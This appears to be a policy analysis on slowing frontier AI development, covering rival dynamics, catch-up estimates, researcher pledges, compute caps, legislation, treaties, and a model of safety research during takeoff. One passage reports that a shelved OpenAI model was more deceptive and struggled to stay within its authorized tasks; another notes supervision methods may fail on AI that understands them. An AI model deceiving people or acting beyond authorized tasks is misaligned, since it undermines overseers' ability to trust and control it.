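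With Grace's numbers, building is always better if the risk is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. In between, it is best to do what the rival does. But in these numbers, the destruction of everything is no worse than losing to the rival. If destruction is ten times worse, the 45% limit falls to about 8%. Two governments that both put the risk at 20% could then hold back if they trusted each other, while a government that put it at 1% would build regardless. So persuading leaders that the risk is real may matter as much as building trust between them.

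### How rivals could catch up

A leader who stops can't count on staying ahead for long. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a rival needs.

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader pauses, a rival with fewer chips that starts with equally good algorithms could catch up by improving them. The table shows how long this would take at that rate and at the faster rate Chan and colleagues used.

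| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 3.7 years |

A rival with few chips would probably take longer than this, because it could run fewer experiments and because some of the largest past improvements help much less in small training runs. But AI that automates research could make algorithms improve faster than they ever have. The table is therefore a reason to doubt decades-long pauses, but not to dismiss a pause of a year or two.

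### Researchers who stop work

Some researchers have quit over safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In October, Yoshua Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Such resignations attract public attention, but a few will hardly change the pace of AI development.

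Under a May 2026 proposal, researchers at seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers made the same pledge. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. No one would have to stop work alone, and governments could learn something about how worried researchers are even before enough of them had signed.

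There are serious practical problems. The organizers would have to check that each person worked at a frontier company without exposing anyone to their employer. Foreign researchers in the United States who lost their jobs might have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and those in China could face worse.

The delay would depend on who took part. A July letter about pacing AI had 1,171 employees as signatories. If that many of the world's 10,000 frontier researchers stopped work for a year, and they were typical researchers, progress would slow by about 9% with a parallel-effort exponent of 0.75, and the field would lose about a month. If they were the most productive 1,171, under the very unequal distribution of productivity that Coelho suggested, the field would lose almost eight months. Both figures assume that nobody replaces them. Stopping work would also put their careers at risk,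 which makes it much harder than signing a letter.

A walkout by AI researchers could also make companies less careful, because those most worried about safety would be the most likely to leave. As AI agents take over more of the work, the remaining staff will find it easier to carry on without the people who left.

### Companies that hold back

A company can slow down without waiting for a law or a treaty. OpenAI appeared to do this in September, when it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

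This shows that a leading company will hold back a release for safety reasons, at least for a while, but not that AI research slowed. A company can still study an unreleased model or use it for research, and its staff can keep working on the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company uses its lead over competitors to slow its research and work on safety. The company can safely slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, so a two-month lead gives it two months for safety work before a competitor catches up. It could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, but its competitors would keep going.

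Some executives now want everyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". According to Gan, Amodei thought this could give safety researchers another year or two. Two months after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a model that was above the earlier trend. The company had probably started developing it before the essay was published, so the release is only weak evidence that his call had no effect.

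Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and a slowdown that applied equally to every company would keep the leader in front. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the rules, though not a reason to reject a slowdown. Amodei has also asked for legislation. In November he published proposed principles for it, along with steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

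### Limits on computing power

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Only a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Large data centers also use so much power that they are hard to hide. A strict limit would need cooperation from the countries that host these companies and data centers.

A limit on the size of individual training runs would miss a lot of AI development, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. Limiting the compute that companies use for research would make more sense, with a cap on training runs as a backup.

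Gan describes one such rule, proposed by the AI Futures Project. In its example, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Gan assumes that a company would otherwise use 50% for this, and that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. The cut would then make research about a third as fast.

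Companies could get around this rule by calling capability research "safety research", and the two can be hard to tell apart. Some projects might use chips that governments had failed to track. Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a cap on training runs would have to fall to an eighth of its original size within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

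Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a large coalition of countries could use compute limits to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less hopeful that they could remain confident for decades. His estimate seems reasonable if the coalition includes both the United States and China and keeps tightening the limits.

### National law

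In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. To become law, the bill needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. In *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, the management professor Tom Davenport thinks federal AI regulation is unlikely for several years because the Trump administration favors large technology companies.

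The magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Any ban is hard to define, because a broad definition covers ordinary products and companies can design around a narrow one. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. But AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so lawmakers would have to decide which kinds of AI assistance to allow.

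Carlsmith prefers a system more like the one for aircraft. Before starting a potentially dangerous stage of development, a company would have to convince an independent regulator that it was safe. Companies could keep competing, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly they could make their case. He is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce this within its own borders, since governments already restrict other dangerous research.

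But national law can't stop work abroad. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the United States is the leader and no other country joins in, a complete American ban could therefore stop the world's AI frontier from advancing for about a year, after which the rival would set the pace.

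### Agreements between countries

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

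Britain wants to begin with broader principles. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact wouldn't necessarily slow AI, but independent checks could later help countries enforce a limit.

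Such a limit would need a way to catch cheating. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification now, and to start with easier steps such as sharing information about accidents. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), among other sources, on how countries could negotiate and verify limits and deter each other from rapidly scaling up automated research.

An agreement to slow AI might resemble the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty might cover data centers, which inspectors can count, and leave out research on algorithms, which they can't easily see. But leaving out something important can be dangerous. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no effective inspections, and the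 Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it.

Carlsmith also points out that it would be difficult to decide when development can continue. To judge whether a new system is safe, international inspectors might have to see its developer's most valuable methods. The United States would worry that Chinese inspectors might pass those methods to a secret Chinese project, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors. A treaty that stopped all development would avoid this problem, but it would provide no way to approve safe systems.

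Countries would also need some response if an agreement broke down. Carlsmith mentions the unusual idea of building approved data centers where other countries could easily attack them. This might make cheating less attractive, but it could also turn a dispute about AI into a war.

An agreement including both the United States and China could probably delay AI development longer than any other option, perhaps by several years, but it is the hardest to reach. Davenport cites a Council on Foreign Relations survey in which 80% of AI experts expected regulation to remain fragmented. About 70% thought a major AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

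### How much time safety research needs

Delay is useful only if people use the time well. Gan models whether a government could promise both to keep the risk low and to avoid falling too far behind a rival.

In the model, a laboratory divides its compute between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can do all the laboratory's coding, to 1, when it beats the best human experts at nearly everything. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes all later models safer. The monthly risk of losing control of AI is roughly:

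risk = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from using the current model, k is the risk from each step to a stronger one, and speed is how fast F rises. Both h and k depend on how capable the AI is. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk. Slowing down spreads the steps over more months but doesn't reduce their total risk, and it exposes people to each model for longer. So a slowdown can increase the overall risk unless safety research works.

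The government promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies in Gan's main example. It also promises that AI will reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. How much a month of safety research reduces the risk is unknown.

In this example, takeoff would normally take 18 months, so the government has 30 months at most. The minimum of about 17 months of pure safety research fits within that limit. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would exceed 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

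Gan proposes doing the safety research first. The laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for up to a year, while its compute supply quadruples. It can then develop AI at the original pace using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. The table shows what the government can promise, depending on the lowest productivity it can't rule out.

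| Lowest possible productivity (assumed level = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Risk of losing control at that productivity | Value of customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The risk without any limits is 75% in Gan's main scenario, so this would be well worth it. But Gan based the assumed productivity of safety research on a judgment, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project judged that enforced risk limits would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan calculated how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause to have the same effect.

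The most doubtful assumption is that what researchers learn from early models will fully protect against much stronger ones. A method for supervising a coding agent might not work on AI that understands the method better than its supervisors do. If half the safety knowledge became useless by the end of takeoff, the policy would require more productive safety research than Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that laboratories obey the rules, that their compute keeps growing during a pause, and that the danger ends when takeoff does.

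Governments need to measure how productive safety research is. If they could show that it was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the loss to customers would fall from 13% to 4.1%. If it turned out to be useless, some slowdowns would increase the risk. Cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute, for example, would raise it by about 5 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer.

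### If China keeps going

The usual objection to slowing down is that China or a reckless company would take the lead. Carlsmith takes this seriously, because AI could give an authoritarian country lasting military and economic dominance. But he and Grace think people too readily assume that rivals won't cooperate. If American leaders wanted to slow down but feared that China would race ahead, China could propose that both slow down.

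Grace also describes a case in which slowing down is better even if the rival races. In this case, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of killing everyone and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work and would be slightly worse at using safe AI. If you race too, each side has an even chance of winning. If you work only on safety, the rival certainly wins, but your research halves the risk from its AI.

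A rough calculation with Grace's numbers suggests that racing loses about 16% of the value of the future, while working on safety loses about 12%. Working on safety is the better choice as long as the rival's AI gets more than about a fifth of the benefit of your research. Sharing that much of the benefit is plausible for published methods that are cheap to use, but less so for methods that make AI slower or more expensive. The answer would also change if the rival winning were much worse than Grace assumes.

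### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If the supply of chips kept doubling every six months, companies would have 16 times as many chips after a two-year pause. They could then go through several generations of AI very quickly.

In Gan's model, a year-long pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory has more chips when it resumes, so it moves through the later stages faster and people spend less time exposed to dangerous models. This result assumes that a step to stronger AI is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. That seems unlikely, because developers would have less time to test each model. The stored-up chips are therefore a real problem, but governments could reduce it by limiting chip production too, or by lifting the limits gradually. Carlsmith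 suggests applying safety standards at each new level of capability instead of relying on a single long pause.

### The cost of waiting

Delay would also postpone any cures and other benefits AI could bring. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if safe superintelligence could prevent all deaths and other catastrophes during that year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe that would ruin humanity's future. The required reduction is smaller for someone who gives great weight to future generations.

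In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause that moves research compute to safety cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. But if the original risk were only 1%, even a year that eliminated it would barely make up for what people alive today would lose by waiting. Carlsmith therefore rejects the idea that development should wait until there is near-certain proof of safety. Nick Bostrom went further in 2026, finding that if only people now alive are considered, delays of more than a few years would rarely benefit them.

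### Abuse by governments

Power over the pace of AI could itself be dangerous. Officials could use it to favor one company, and checking that nobody was secretly improving algorithms might require surveillance that many people would find frightening. Carlsmith worries most about plans that merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules.

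Within a country, the best protection is to separate the regulator from the developers. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, decides whether aircraft are safe but doesn't build them. Between countries, this is harder because rivals may not trust any inspector to be neutral. They could still divide oversight among several independent bodies and set expiry dates for the controls. These measures would reduce the danger, but an agreement with an expiry date might end just when companies were about to build the riskiest systems.

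Power could also become concentrated if nobody slows AI development. During a fast takeoff, one company or government could gain a great deal of power just by being ahead.

### Why takeoff speed matters

A fast takeoff makes each month of delay more valuable. Adding 12 months would triple the time for safety work in a six-month takeoff, but extend it by only a tenth in a ten-year takeoff. In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. An early pause helps much more than a late one. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would increase the risk, because the current model would already be dangerous. Governments would therefore have to act before most people could see the danger.

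Governments would also have less time to agree. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The countries that negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty finished the text in ten days, partly because they had already worked through many of the arguments in eight years of on-and-off discussions.

A slower takeoff would give governments more time to negotiate and would probably produce more of the accidents that persuade people to act. It would also give more countries and companies time to catch up, so an agreement might need more members.

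Preparation matters most if takeoff is fast. A government that already tracked chips and had the legal power to limit research compute could impose a limit within weeks, while one that started drafting a law only when the acceleration became obvious might not finish until takeoff was over.
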